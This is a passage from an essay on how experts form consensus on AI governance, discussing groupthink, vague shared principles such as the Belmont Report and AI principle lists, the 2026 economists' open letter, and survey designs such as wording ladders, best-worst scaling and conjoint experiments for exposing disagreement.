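The geneticists assumed that visible disagreement would cost them trust. Dellsén argues that for a rational reader it should often do the opposite.

When nearly all experts accept a theory, they may have weighed the evidence separately, or most of them may have uncritically adopted the majority's opinion, which Dellsén calls "Groupthink". French physicists did something like this in the early twentieth century, when several reported seeing "N-rays", a nonexistent form of radiation that their eminent colleague René Blondlot had claimed to discover. Groupthink tends to produce unanimity, so a few remaining dissenters are a sign that the experts were thinking for themselves.

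Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. A layperson starts out thinking that a theory is as likely to be true as false, and that there is a 30 percent chance of groupthink. If groupthink occurs, all the experts accept the theory 60 percent of the time if it is true and 40 percent of the time if it is false. If they judge separately, all of them accept a true theory 10 percent of the time, and all but a few accept it 60 percent of the time. For a false theory, these figures are 0 and 2 percent.

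| What the layperson sees | Chance if theory is true | Chance if theory is false | Resulting confidence in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every expert accepts it | 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25% | 0.3 × 40% + 0 = 12% | 25 ÷ 37 = 68% |
| All but a few accept it | 0.7 × 60% = 42% | 0.7 × 2% = 1.4% | 42 ÷ 43.4 = 97% |

If there were no chance of groupthink, unanimity would be the better sign that a theory is true, because in this example separate judges would never all accept a false one. Dellsén also limits the argument to questions on which experts could plausibly be wrong, so unanimity among geographers is no reason to doubt that the Earth is round.

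An earlier paper, Dellsén, in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, makes a similar argument about disagreement on neighbouring questions. Experts who agree too easily on one claim will probably agree too easily on others, so if they argue about the others, their agreement on the first is more impressive. In probabilistic terms, disagreement elsewhere strengthens a consensus exactly when:

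P(disagreement elsewhere | consensus on a justified claim) > P(disagreement elsewhere | consensus on an unjustified claim)

The condition is plausible for most sciences, though probability theory doesn't guarantee it. Applied to the 1956 panel, it suggests that by hiding how fiercely they argued about measuring harm, the geneticists gave readers less reason to believe them when they agreed that radiation causes mutations.

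This argument lends only a little support to the AGI survey. Its respondents disagreed with so little that they hardly look like people who argue about everything else. They answered separately, without seeing a running tally, which rules out the simplest kind of groupthink. But people who read the same papers and go to the same workshops may have conformed before they took the survey. Dellsén also restricts the argument to matters of fact, and would not extend it to moral claims if no moral claim can be true or justified. It may therefore support the claim that audits find dangerous flaws without showing that labs owe the public an audit.

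### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a 2023 summit in Britain, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025, before a summit in Paris. Yoshua Bengio led a group of 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The report mainly gathers and summarises evidence, but it also identifies points on which experts already agreed.

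The International AI Safety Report could record disagreement because it didn't have to recommend a policy. The 2025 edition says that some experts consider it implausible that people will lose control of AI systems, some consider it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Readers learn much more from this than from a sentence all three groups could accept, such as "loss of control is an important concern". But the passage doesn't show what evidence would change the experts' minds or how many hold each view, and its wording would be the same if 90 of the 96 agreed.

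On open-weight models, the authors did report a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness by "marginal" risk, meaning the risk that an open model adds to what already exists. Experts can accept that and still disagree about how large the added risk is. They can also disagree about what to compare the model with, since it may add a lot to what people could find with a search engine and almost nothing to what another open model already offers.

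### The proposal for NeurIPS

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that gathering evidence isn't enough and that no established body tries to form a consensus among AI scientists. The proposal is for NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to do it. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. (Bommasani wrote the main argument before the United Nations created its own scientific panel on AI, whose function then remained unclear.)

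The IPCC is the model for reaching expert consensus. Its authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument rather than by vote. If they fail, they can describe competing interpretations, attach dissenting comments, and express uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods. Governments edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science. Bommasani acknowledges that a group seeking consensus tends to concentrate on expected outcomes, which it can agree on, and may play down extreme possibilities. AI experts disagree most about these extreme possibilities.

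NeurIPS could start with three pilots: a standing working group, a track for papers on consensus, and debates with surveys before and after the conference. The surveys are the most promising way to learn how agreement comes about, because they would record opinions before the discussion. They would need to follow the same people and ask for their reasons. Otherwise, a rise in agreement would have the same three possible explanations as it does in a Delphi study.

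Bommasani expects critics to reply that AI researchers are too divided. Some of them expect AI to displace all human labour by 2027, while others think of it as an important but normal technology. Bommasani gives three answers:

- Climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and reached consensus only through long effort, so AI researchers should at least try.
- People who disagree about fundamentals can find common ground that is useful but not obvious, such as the need for better ways of measuring AI systems.
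- Where they can't agree on an answer, they can agree on how to reduce the uncertainty. The consensus on marginal risk is Bommasani's example.

The first answer is a fair reason to try, but the comparison with climate science has limits. Climate scientists could check their models against decades of temperature records, while researchers who disagree about what AI will be like in 2030 can't yet check anyone's prediction. Each new generation of AI models may also change the question.

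The second answer is more convincing if someone specifies what to measure. Nearly every researcher can support "better measurement", including those who want to prove their opponents' fears baseless. Researchers agree on something worthwhile when they accept a particular test in advance and say what they would conclude from each result. Similar detail would also strengthen the third answer, because agreeing to use marginal risk settles little until people agree on the baseline.

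Bommasani suggests beginning with narrower questions, such as which tests of AI models are reliable and how to decide which models a law should cover. Some researchers favour deciding coverage by a threshold based on the computing power used in training, some reject it as a poor guide to risk, and others would use it only alongside better indicators. Illinois has already put a computing threshold into law, so legislators evidently won't wait for researchers to agree. A working group could help legislators by reporting how many of its members hold each position, and how well each proposed threshold would have picked out the models that later proved dangerous.

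NeurIPS would also have to address its dependence on the AI industry, which provides much of its funding and employs many of its attendees. Bommasani lists the composition of the conference's leadership as another concern, and proposes handling these conflicts of interest much as NeurIPS already does in peer review. A reviewer with a conflict can pass a paper to someone else, but a rule on computing thresholds would affect every large AI company at once. Miller's condition of social diversity would therefore require enough participants without a stake in those companies for their views to be reported separately. If industry researchers and independent academics supported a threshold by similar margins, company interests would be a less likely explanation for the result than if only the combined figure reached a majority.

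## When agreement on vague wording does real work

People who disagree about fundamentals have written constitutions, a declaration of human rights and rules for medical experiments, often by leaving out the hardest questions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of agreement "incompletely theorized". People may agree on a ruling but not on the theory behind it, or on an abstract principle but not on how to rule in particular cases. A defence of one kind of agreement doesn't automatically apply to the other.

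### Shared rulings and shared abstractions

Suppose three judges hear the case of a tenant whose landlord locked her out without warning. One judge cares most about keeping promises, another about the general welfare and the third about human dignity. All three can rule that the law entitled her to thirty days' notice without first settling their philosophical differences. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes legal disputes in which participants agree on a result and a fairly narrow reason for it, and move to something more particular when an abstraction divides them. Sunstein values this as a source of social stability and a way for people with different convictions to show one another respect. His lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* open with a passage from John Stuart Mill, who noticed that people with different ultimate standards often agree about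 "secondary ends".

People can agree on an abstract principle, such as freedom of speech or equality under the law, and disagree about what it requires in particular cases. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, considers such agreements crucial to making constitutions, and agreements on particular practices crucial to living under them. Delegates who had to settle every future dispute about speech before adopting a constitution would probably never adopt one.

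Most AI principles are shared abstractions. Experts who endorse "human oversight" are like delegates voting for free speech, because they have agreed on wording but may still disagree about every case. Anyone who cites Sunstein to defend vague AI principles therefore needs his argument about constitutions, because his 1995 article emphasises agreement about particulars, which few lists of AI principles contain.

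The argument about constitutions also depends on what happens after the vote. In 1868 the United States added a promise of "the equal protection of the laws" to its Constitution. The Supreme Court ruled in 1896 that states could segregate railway carriages despite that promise, and in 1954 that they could not segregate public schools. The broad wording let the country put off the question for generations, which did great harm to Black citizens. But it also gave the lawyers who challenged school segregation a text to sue under, in a court that could give a binding answer.

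The Illinois rule that auditors must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for an audit is about as vague as the Asilomar principles, but a judge can decide what it means if a company and the state disagree. A list of AI principles normally has no court to settle such disputes, so two Asilomar signatories who disagree about what "assured" means can go on disagreeing.

### Human rights, if nobody asks why

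The French philosopher Jacques Maritain gave the best-known defence of agreeing without shared reasons. In 1947 UNESCO asked scholars and public figures for their views on the philosophical basis of human rights, while a separate UN commission was drafting what became the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In an introduction to a selection of the replies, Maritain described a meeting at which someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The champions replied that they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why". Maritain thought that people with incompatible philosophies could still agree on practical rules, and that demanding a common justification would only divide them.

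The anthropologist Mark Goodale, who studied the survey's records for *Letters to the Contrary* (2018), doubts that UNESCO found anything like worldwide agreement. Most of the replies came from Western Europe and North America, and respondents disagreed about more than reasons, with some sceptical of the whole idea of universal rights. The American anthropologist Melville Herskovits asked how a declaration could apply to all human beings without simply stating the values of Europe and America. Goodale also found that the survey had little influence on the commission that drafted the declaration. Most of the people UNESCO consulted were not drafters, so Maritain's story is poor evidence of how the drafters came to agree.

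The UN General Assembly adopted the declaration in December 1948 with 48 votes in favour, none against and 8 abstentions. Some of the abstaining governments objected to the rights themselves. Saudi Arabia, for example, opposed the freedom to change one's religion. Governments took until 1966 to turn the declaration into binding law, and they ended up with two treaties, one for civil and political rights and one for economic, social and cultural rights. The United States has ratified only the first, so the declaration had only postponed the dispute about whether a state owes its citizens things like housing and health care.

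Even so, the declaration was influential. Both treaties build on it, and drafters of many national constitutions borrowed from it. Its blunt passages may have helped. It forbids slavery and torture without exceptions, and nobody needs a theory of rights to see that a slave market breaks the rule. It is much harder to name an AI system that somebody would want to build and that plainly violates "AI should align with human values."

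### Eleven commissioners and their cases

In 1974 the US Congress created a commission to recommend rules for research on human beings, after the public learned that government doctors had for decades left Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis. The eleven commissioners included physicians, lawyers, scientists and ethicists with varied religious and secular views. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked for the commission, recalled in *The Tyranny of Principles* (1981) that the members could usually agree on what researchers should be allowed to do in particular kinds of cases, such as experiments involving children, but appealed to different principles when they explained their votes.

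Toulmin's recollection conveniently supports his argument that ethics should start from cases. The members may also have relied on shared principles they did not state. But their recommendations were specific enough to act on, and many went into federal regulations that review boards at American hospitals and universities still apply.

The same commission also agreed on three abstract principles in the Belmont Report: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. These are now better known than the commission's recommendations. The members finished the report in 1978, after working through research on fetuses, prisoners and children, so they could point to cases they had already decided to show what they meant by "justice". People who sign a list of AI principles after a weekend meeting have no such cases to point to.

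Mittelstadt, whose doubts about abstract principles came up earlier, argues that medicine can work with broad principles because it has four things that AI development lacks:

- a common aim, the patient's health, and a duty to put the patient's interests first
- a long professional history, with established norms of good conduct
- tested methods for turning principles into practice
- legal and professional accountability, so that a doctor who breaks the rules can lose the right to practise

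Without these, Mittelstadt warns, a consensus on principles can hide deep political disagreement. A bank and the applicants it rejects can all endorse fairness in automated lending, even if the bank means equal treatment under its existing criteria and the applicants want different criteria. Clearer wording would expose that conflict but not resolve it, because each side stands to lose money if the other gets its way. Mittelstadt was writing in 2019, and the list is now slightly out of date, because Illinois can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, which is at least some legal accountability.

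### A proposal for two camps of AI researchers

In 2021 the AI policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to a split in their own field. Some researchers worked on present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and others on the dangers of much more capable future systems. Stix and Maas thought people had exaggerated the differences, and that policymakers would listen more to a united field than to one that quarrelled in public. They proposed that the two groups set aside their theoretical disputes and back the same policies, each for its own reasons.

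| Possible shared policy | Reason for those concerned with the near term | Reason for those concerned with the long term |
|---|---|---|
| More caution about publishing research that others could misuse | criminals and propagandists could use the results | open development of advanced AI could eventually be dangerous |
| Limits on systems that covertly steer people's behaviour | companies and authorities already manipulate and monitor people | one group or generation could lock in its values for good |

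They would use agreement on vague wording only where the underlying dispute won't be settled soon and a practical problem can't wait. They admitted that they were assuming both are true of AI, and that others might not share those assumptions.

Stix and Maas support their case for unity with historical examples. A public quarrel in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley over what nanotechnology could do left the field with a reputation for pointless division. Biologists did better at Asilomar in 1975, where they set shared standards for work with recombinant DNA. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who agreed that missile defences were a mistake contributed to the 1972 treaty limiting them. Three chosen examples can't show that unity usually works, but the last one does support Stix and Maas over people who merely want more signatures, because those scientists had united behind a concrete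 goal.

Stix and Maas also described how such an agreement can fail. It can be brittle, because people who never discussed their reasons don't know where their views will diverge, and a change in the technology may suddenly expose the differences. It can also come too early, because two groups that settle for policy X may stop a conversation that would have led both to prefer policy Y.

Agreement on vague wording can also be sloppy. Stix and Maas contrast a certification scheme with named safety tests, which a company can act on, with the statement that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". They call an agreement that goes no further than that statement "a worst-of-both-worlds scenario", because it discourages people from arguing about the principle and produces no policy either. So two of the clearest advocates of incompletely theorized agreement in AI would not defend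 the typical list of principles.

The response to the 2023 Pause Letter fits their advice to leave theory out. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, all known for work on present harms, publicly agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarking AI-generated media. But they criticised the letter because they thought its talk of powerful future minds was hype that drew attention away from what companies were doing now. The June 2026 letter on screening sales of synthetic biological materials was limited to one measure, and the heads of three competing AI businesses signed it.

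### Abstraction as the first draft of a rule

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, a 2023 expert survey, calls the high agreement on its abstract statements "a feature, not a bug", because it treats that agreement as a first step towards detailed rules. The paper sets out a simple model of how a safety practice becomes law. Companies try out different practices, some of these become accepted as best practice, standards bodies write them down, and legislators put the standards into law. The survey was meant mainly for the second step, in which practices become accepted. On this view, asking experts exactly how an audit should work would have been premature, because the survey was meant to find out which practices deserved that much attention.

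One good reason to ask abstract questions first is that a standards body can't write fifty detailed rules at once. The survey gave it some idea of where to begin, so it could start with rules on audits and leave those on notifying rival labs for later.

Sorting practices by their support in the abstract can also cause a good idea to be misjudged. Notifying other labs before a deployment had the lowest support of any practice, yet no respondent disagreed that labs should share security information with one another. Both practices involve giving useful information to competitors. Perhaps the experts disliked telling competitors about a launch but would have supported telling them about a dangerous flaw found just before it. A regulator who gave up on information sharing between labs because of the first result would overlook this possibility.

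The defence also assumes that somebody goes back to the experts. Illinois legislators took the later steps for auditing and ended up with audits of something other than the model. That may be an improvement, but 98 percent support for the abstract practice doesn't show that it is. The researchers could find out whether the experts think so by sending the Illinois clause to the same 51 people.

### Making a worry respectable

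A vague text may also be useful without leading to any rule, if it makes people willing to discuss something they had avoided. An early commenter on the 2023 extinction statement, in a forum discussion titled *Statement on AI Extinction*, was heartened to see the names of the philosopher David Chalmers, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Taiwan's Audrey Tang, who had not said much about the issue in public. The commenter thought so simple a sentence would bring in a broad coalition and keep the discussion on topic. (It did the first better than the second, judging by Bruce Schneier's surprise at the headlines.)

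*We Must Act Now*, the economists' open letter of July 2026, was meant to do something similar. In three numbered paragraphs, it says that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years, and that this could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, bringing both large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards. The last paragraph, which had put off Andrew McAfee, calls for understanding these changes and steering AI towards complementing people.

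The organisers' announcement, *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), includes statements from several defenders. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford warned that "AI capabilities are advancing far faster than our understanding of the economic implications". Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who was on leave at Anthropic, said that earlier technologies had given societies decades to adapt and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wanted "a coordinated effort to bring clarity to a confusing situation".

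In Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet*, Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, conceded that the text can seem "fairly anodyne". Newton still took it seriously, partly because Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, Nobel laureates with a record of scepticism about AI, had signed it. Brynjolfsson told the New York Times that the goal was to get economists and policymakers to take AI's disruptive potential more seriously.

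The signatures don't mean that economists now share a forecast. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Eight expected no net change, five a net loss and three a net gain. Members of all three groups could sign a text that says only what "may" and "could" happen. But a young economist who wants to study mass job loss can now point to 16 Nobel laureates who consider it a serious possibility, and a civil servant can use the same list to get the subject onto an agenda. The effect is hard to measure, because the sceptics had presumably changed their minds before they signed.

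### Karpf's objection

The political scientist Dave Karpf saw the same letter as publicity. In *On the Strategic Function of Anodyne Statements* (2026), he argues that the value of AI companies depends heavily on looking like the future, so the industry needs a steady supply of news about how fast and how completely AI will change the world. When product announcements run short, a manifesto or an open letter can take their place. Karpf thinks the Pause Letter of 2023 and a widely read 2025 scenario about superintelligence served this purpose, although no pause followed the letter and events have not matched the scenario.

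The economists' letter would then have its effect through its alarming title and its famous signatories, several of them sceptics, and its three paragraphs of text would hardly matter. Karpf calls those paragraphs "substance-free" and compares them to a letter that practically every political scientist would sign, saying that elections might become less competitive, that this could matter for democracy, and that governments should fund political science.

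Karpf argues persuasively that the first two paragraphs commit signatories to very little. The claim about the industry is harder to assess. It is about the effects of such letters, so it could be true even if every organiser was sincere, but Karpf doesn't offer evidence that the letter affected investors or changed public expectations. Acemoglu would also be an unlikely participant in a publicity campaign, since he signed believing that the industry's pursuit of AGI is "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work".

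The letter also has some substance, because McAfee was not the only person who disagreed with it. Axios quotes John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution, who was glad that no policymaker had decided to steer the steam engine and thought that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Cochrane and Acemoglu seem to have understood "steer" in the same way, but Acemoglu wanted it and Cochrane didn't.

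### Who gets to claim the text

If a text is broad enough for both Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen to sign, people who disagree can each cite it in support of their own position. Within days of the launch, Acemoglu wrote that steering AI "must be a first priority" and that he was "happy that many thought leaders have agreed". In the Fortune article *We are driving in the fog*, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote that nearly the same people were asking for better evidence, and described the letter as neither a policy platform nor a set of predictions. The wording allows both readings because it calls for understanding and steering without saying which comes first.

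Smith (2026), in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, explains the dispute that the word "steer" hides. Smith thinks nobody can know in advance whether a technology will replace workers or help them. James Watt couldn't have predicted most uses of steam power, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton forecast the end of human radiologists shortly before hospitals began hiring more of them. If Smith is right, a panel that tried to favour worker-friendly AI would hand out rewards and punishments more or less at random. Acemoglu evidently believes that somebody can do better. The letter doesn't mention whether such predictions are possible, though two economists who agreed on that question would probably agree about most of the letter.

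The economist Brad DeLong (2026), who reposted Smith's essay, suspected that a "deliberately fuzzy" manifesto was meant to draw people towards one faction's agenda, though he did not know which faction's. He might still have signed if asked, because the text seemed "such a slender thing". That reaction is natural, and a faction would rely on it to collect signatures from outsiders.

Politicians may simplify the letter further. *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions* (2026) predicts that they will miss the careful "may" and "could", forget the part about understanding, and hear only that they must do something. They already had proposals, including a moratorium on data centres and a tax on AI usage. As a warning, the essay cites the European Union's 2016 data protection law, which was meant to protect consumers but also increased market concentration. The letter gives opportunities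 nearly as much space as risks, but there is already some sign that this balance got lost. The New York Times headline that Karpf quotes had economists and technology leaders warning of "A.I. Threats".

### Conditions for a useful first step

The people who make a vague agreement should know what they have left open. Toulmin's commissioners knew that they disagreed about principles, so a new argument about principles wouldn't have surprised them or undone their recommendations. The economists could have added a sentence to the letter saying that signatories disagree about whether governments should steer companies toward building certain kinds of AI. Some people would then have found the letter less stirring. Acemoglu could still have argued for steering, but he couldn't have claimed that the other signatories had endorsed it.

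Someone also has to be responsible for filling the gaps, preferably by a deadline and with the power to make the answer binding. Courts do this for constitutions, and Congress was waiting for the research commission's report. *We Must Act Now* gives the job to economists, policymakers and technology leaders in general, so each can reasonably wait for the others.

Agreement on vague wording is more useful if the signatories can act together straight away. The economists are better placed to do this than Karpf allows. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of how exposed jobs are to AI, and Lichtenberg reports that the measures differed most on the jobs people consider most at risk, such as telemarketing, tax preparation and writing. Some measures track what workers use AI for, and others estimate what AI could do. Economists who want to steer AI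 and economists who would leave it alone both need to know which measure best predicts job losses, and they could agree now on the data needed to find out. Better data is one of Brynjolfsson's highest priorities.

The last thing to check is who gains from the delay. While experts work out what an audit should involve, companies can go on releasing models that no outsider has examined. Someone who opposes audits can endorse the principle and then debate the details for years without losing anything, but the delay takes time from anyone who thinks the models are dangerous. A deadline, or a temporary rule that applies until the parties agree on a better one, would share the burden of delay more fairly.

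With jobs, people disagree about whether waiting does any harm. Smith points out that employment rates for Americans in their early twenties are about where they were before ChatGPT. In Brynjolfsson's payroll data, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is shrinking by more than 4 percent a year. Both can be true, since young people may be finding other work. But Smith can comfortably wait for a more specific letter, while someone who takes the payroll figures as the start of a larger decline will want the signatories to get to the details soon.

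## Questions that make disagreement visible

Surveys can get to some of those details before anyone drafts a rule, if the questions are specific enough for experts to disagree about. Decision analysts, who help people choose under uncertainty, have a way to check whether a question is specific enough. Ronald Howard, who wrote *Decision Analysis* (1988), imagined a clairvoyant who knows every past, present and future event and measurement but has no judgment. A question is clear if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means.

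The question "Will it be hot in Chicago tomorrow?" fails this test because the clairvoyant would have to ask how hot, where in the city and at what time. It would pass if reworded as "Will the thermometer at O'Hare airport read above 30°C at noon tomorrow?"

### Three principles and a clairvoyant

One can test a principle by asking whether a particular company followed it last year. The clairvoyant can answer that from what the company did, whereas saying what AI companies should do requires judgment.

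| Principle | What the clairvoyant would have to ask | A version the clairvoyant could check |
|---|---|---|
| AI should align with human values | Whose values? In which situations? How closely? | The model refused all 1,000 requests for help with biological weapons in a published test |
| AI systems should be subject to human oversight | Must a person approve each decision, or only be able to stop the system? | A doctor approved each discharge that the hospital's system recommended before the patient left |
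| Labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models | Who counts as a third party? What counts as an audit? Which models are powerful? | Before releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the lab let a firm with no financial stake in it test the model for 30 days |

The version in the first row covers only a small part of the original principle. A model could refuse all 1,000 requests and still deceive its users. An organiser would need dozens of such statements to cover what people mean by human values, and experts would disagree about which ones to include. The version in the third row loses much less of its original principle, because an audit is already fairly definite.

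Someone could still quibble about what "test" means in the last row. No everyday sentence is completely precise, so it makes sense to stop adding definitions once they would no longer change anyone's answer.

Regulators who consult experts follow similar rules. According to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, the European Food Safety Authority wants questions for experts to specify the region and period, define the units, and ask about something observable in principle.

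### One statement for 20,085 scientists

Even a question about physics can fail the test. In June 2022, Peter Vickers, a philosopher at Durham University, emailed scientists there to ask whether they agreed that colours "don't exist in the external world" and are just a way people represent that world in their minds. He expected a consensus because, as he told the news site Coda Story, textbook science holds that grass isn't really green and only reflects light of a certain wavelength. Some replied that colour is an objective property of grass, while others insisted that only the light is physical. This dispute made the results nearly useless, and a clairvoyant who knew every wavelength would still have had to ask what Vickers meant by a colour.

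The next statement was much clearer. In June 2023, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues asked 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries whether science had established "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19 (*Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, 2024). Each scientist got a short personal email, nearly always from an academic at their own institution, with a link to this one statement and a five-point scale. Answering took about ten seconds. The researchers received 6,807 answers, a response rate of 33.9 percent. Four other recent surveys of scientists that they cite had rates between 7 and 25 percent.

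Of those who answered, 93.2 percent agreed. The figure was 95.2 percent after the first 4,505 answers, so only about 89 percent of the remaining 2,302 people agreed. Most of them presumably answered because of a reminder. If the scientists who never answered were even more doubtful, 93.2 percent is too high an estimate for the whole group.

It may also be too low, because some scientists seem to have disagreed with the wording. One explained that a virus triggers Covid but many things cause it, including lifestyle and other illnesses. Others may hold that science never puts anything beyond reasonable doubt. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research body, only 78 percent agreed. Six months later the researchers emailed 577 scientists there a statement in Spanish that scientific evidence shows Covid is caused by a virus. This time 142 of the 143 who replied agreed.

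The new wording is the most likely reason for the jump, but the second survey also had no reminder, and the scientists who answer before a reminder seem the most inclined to agree. Sending each wording to a random half of the scientists in the same week would have ruled out this other explanation.

Vickers and colleagues suggest treating 93 percent as a baseline for what a solid consensus looks like with this method. In the 2023 survey of AGI experts, 98 percent supported third-party audits, but that does not make the case for audits stronger than the case that a virus causes Covid. The AGI survey's researchers picked 92 specialists, and "beyond reasonable doubt" is a stricter standard than "should". Percentages from different surveys are comparable only if their methods and wording are similar.

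The network has since grown to 80 institutions with about 50,000 scientists, enough to test many wordings on random groups. It leaves out scientists in industry, who made up about half of the AGI survey's respondents, so it would need to add them before it could represent AI experts.

### A ladder of audit rules

A survey could use a series of wordings instead of two, with each version adding one detail to the one before. The table shows how this might work for the statement on audits, using invented percentages.

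| Version | Detail added | Agree | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none: labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models | 98% | |
| 2 | a government agency picks the auditor from a list of independent firms | 91% | −7 |
| 3 | the auditor can fine-tune the model and run its own tests for 30 days | 86% | −5 |
| 4 | the rule applies from January 1, 2028 | 84% | −2 |
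| 5 | the lab can't release the model unless the auditor approves | 60% | −24 |
| 6 | the lab pays, up to $5 million per model | 52% | −8 |

Each expert sees only one version, chosen at random, so the six groups should hold similar opinions on average. A large difference between neighbouring versions must therefore come from the added detail. More than half of the total fall happens when the auditor gains the power to block a release. A legislator would learn that the experts disagree mainly about this power, which the Illinois law of 2026 doesn't give auditors, and much less about access or dates.

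Prothro and Grigg's applications of democratic principles differed from the principles in several ways at once, so it was hard to tell what had put voters off. Neighbouring versions on the ladder differ in only one respect, so every version should define "powerful" identically and use the same verb. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* included a statement that labs "should strongly consider" releasing powerful models only through an online interface, and the researchers thought a plain "should" might have got less support.

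The drop in support at each version depends on the order in which details are added. Someone who objects to both blocking and the cost withdraws support at version 5, so the drop at version 6 understates how many people object to the cost. A second sequence that adds the cost first would correct this. Each drop is also a net figure. When the starting date is added, support could fall by two points because 2 percent of people withdraw support, or because 10 percent withdraw it and 8 percent who had wanted more time support the proposal again.

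A fall in agreement also doesn't show whether people want a stricter or a weaker rule. One expert may reject version 2 because the government has too much influence over the auditor, and another because the listed firms will still hope for consulting work from the labs. Asking everyone who disagrees whether the rule is too strict or too weak would distinguish these objections.

Support also tends to fall as a statement gets longer, because it contains more to dislike. If 90 percent of experts accept each of five details, independently of the others, only 59 percent accept all five. To estimate this effect, the survey could include a version with a trivial addition, such as the file format of the audit report. If that addition lowers support by four points, a five-point drop after a substantive addition is weak evidence that experts object to its substance.

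With 600 experts, 100 per version, the standard error of the 24-point fall would be about 6 points, so the fall would be clearly distinguishable from chance. With 51 experts, there would be eight or nine per version and the standard error would be about 21 points. In a field that small, it would be better to show everyone all six versions and ask which they support. Half could start with version 1 and half with version 6, because people who have just agreed to five versions may feel they ought to agree to the sixth. The researchers could then see who stopped agreeing at each step and ask them why.

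### Making experts choose

An expert can approve of even the most detailed version of the audit rule and still approve of everything else on the list. But an expert who strongly agrees with audits, red teaming and staged deployment can't rank all three first, so ranking shows priorities that separate ratings hide. Rankings don't show how strongly an expert prefers one item to the next, and people tend to get careless in the middle of a long list.

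Best-worst scaling breaks a long list into small sets. The respondent sees, say, four practices at a time and picks the most and the least important. Those two clicks settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. The simplest score for a practice is:

Score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) ÷ times shown

If an expert sees audits in four sets and picks them as best twice and as worst once, audits score (2 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.25. Practices that everyone would rate "strongly agree" can get very different scores.

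Asking experts to divide a fixed budget shows more directly how far apart they are. If a lab has $10 million to spend on safety, two experts might both put audits first, but one gives them $3 million and the other $8 million. The survey should specify what each practice costs, or the experts will guess differently. Uuk and colleagues used a crude version of this method when they asked experts to pick ten of 27 measures, which treated every measure as equally expensive.

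None of these questions measures how much an expert values the list as a whole. An expert who thinks all the practices are vital could rank them the same way as one who thinks they are all a waste of time, so a survey also needs a question about whether labs should adopt each one.

*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022) shows that asking people to choose between values can reveal disagreement that asking them to endorse each one would hide. The researchers asked a representative US sample, online workers and AI practitioners which of two conflicting values should take priority. All three groups put safety ahead of autonomy and transparency. But the representative sample split almost evenly between fairness and performance, while practitioners favoured fairness more often. People also tended to prefer performance in a medical system and a streaming service,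 but fairness in banking and marketing.

A forced choice can make a slight preference look like a firm one. To check for this, *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) asked 1,789 US adults to choose twice between each pair of five values for AI, with the order of the options reversed the second time. The 1,649 people left after exclusions made the same choice both times in 79 percent of pairs on average. They took nine seconds longer on pairs where they switched, which the researchers interpret as a sign of indifference rather than carelessness. A survey that asked only once would have counted those switched choices as preferences.

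### Conjoint experiments

A conjoint experiment varies several features at once. Marketing researchers had used the method for decades before Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) showed political scientists how to estimate the effect of each feature. An expert might, for example, have to choose between two audit proposals that differ in several features.

| | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
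| Who picks the auditor | the lab | a government agency |
| Access | normal use of the model | fine-tuning |
| Starting date | 2027 | 2028 |
| If the model fails | a public report | no release |
| Who pays | the lab | the government |

A computer fills in each cell at random, and the expert chooses one proposal from each of ten such pairs. The main result for each feature is its average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is how much the probability that people choose a proposal changes when that feature changes, averaged over all combinations of the other features. The AMCE is simple to estimate if the computer sets every feature independently.

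AMCE of blocking = share of blocking proposals chosen − share of non-blocking proposals chosen

Fifty experts would make 500 choices, each between two proposals. About half of the 1,000 proposals would block the release of a failed model. If the experts chose 200 of the 500 blocking proposals and 300 of the 500 others, the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of blocking release would be 40% − 60% = −20 percentage points.

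This doesn't mean that 40 percent of experts support blocking, because in about half of the pairs both proposals have the same rule on blocking, so the rule can't affect the choice. If 125 pairs contain two blocking proposals, experts have to choose a blocking proposal in all 125, whether they like it or not. In the 250 pairs where the rules differ, experts chose the blocking proposal only 75 times, or 30 percent of the time.

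An average can also hide an even split. If half of the experts always choose the proposal that blocks releases and the other half always choose the one that doesn't, the AMCE is zero, just as it would be if nobody cared whether releases were blocked. Anyone looking for disagreement therefore has to examine individual or group choices as well as the average.

### What 50 experts can and can't show

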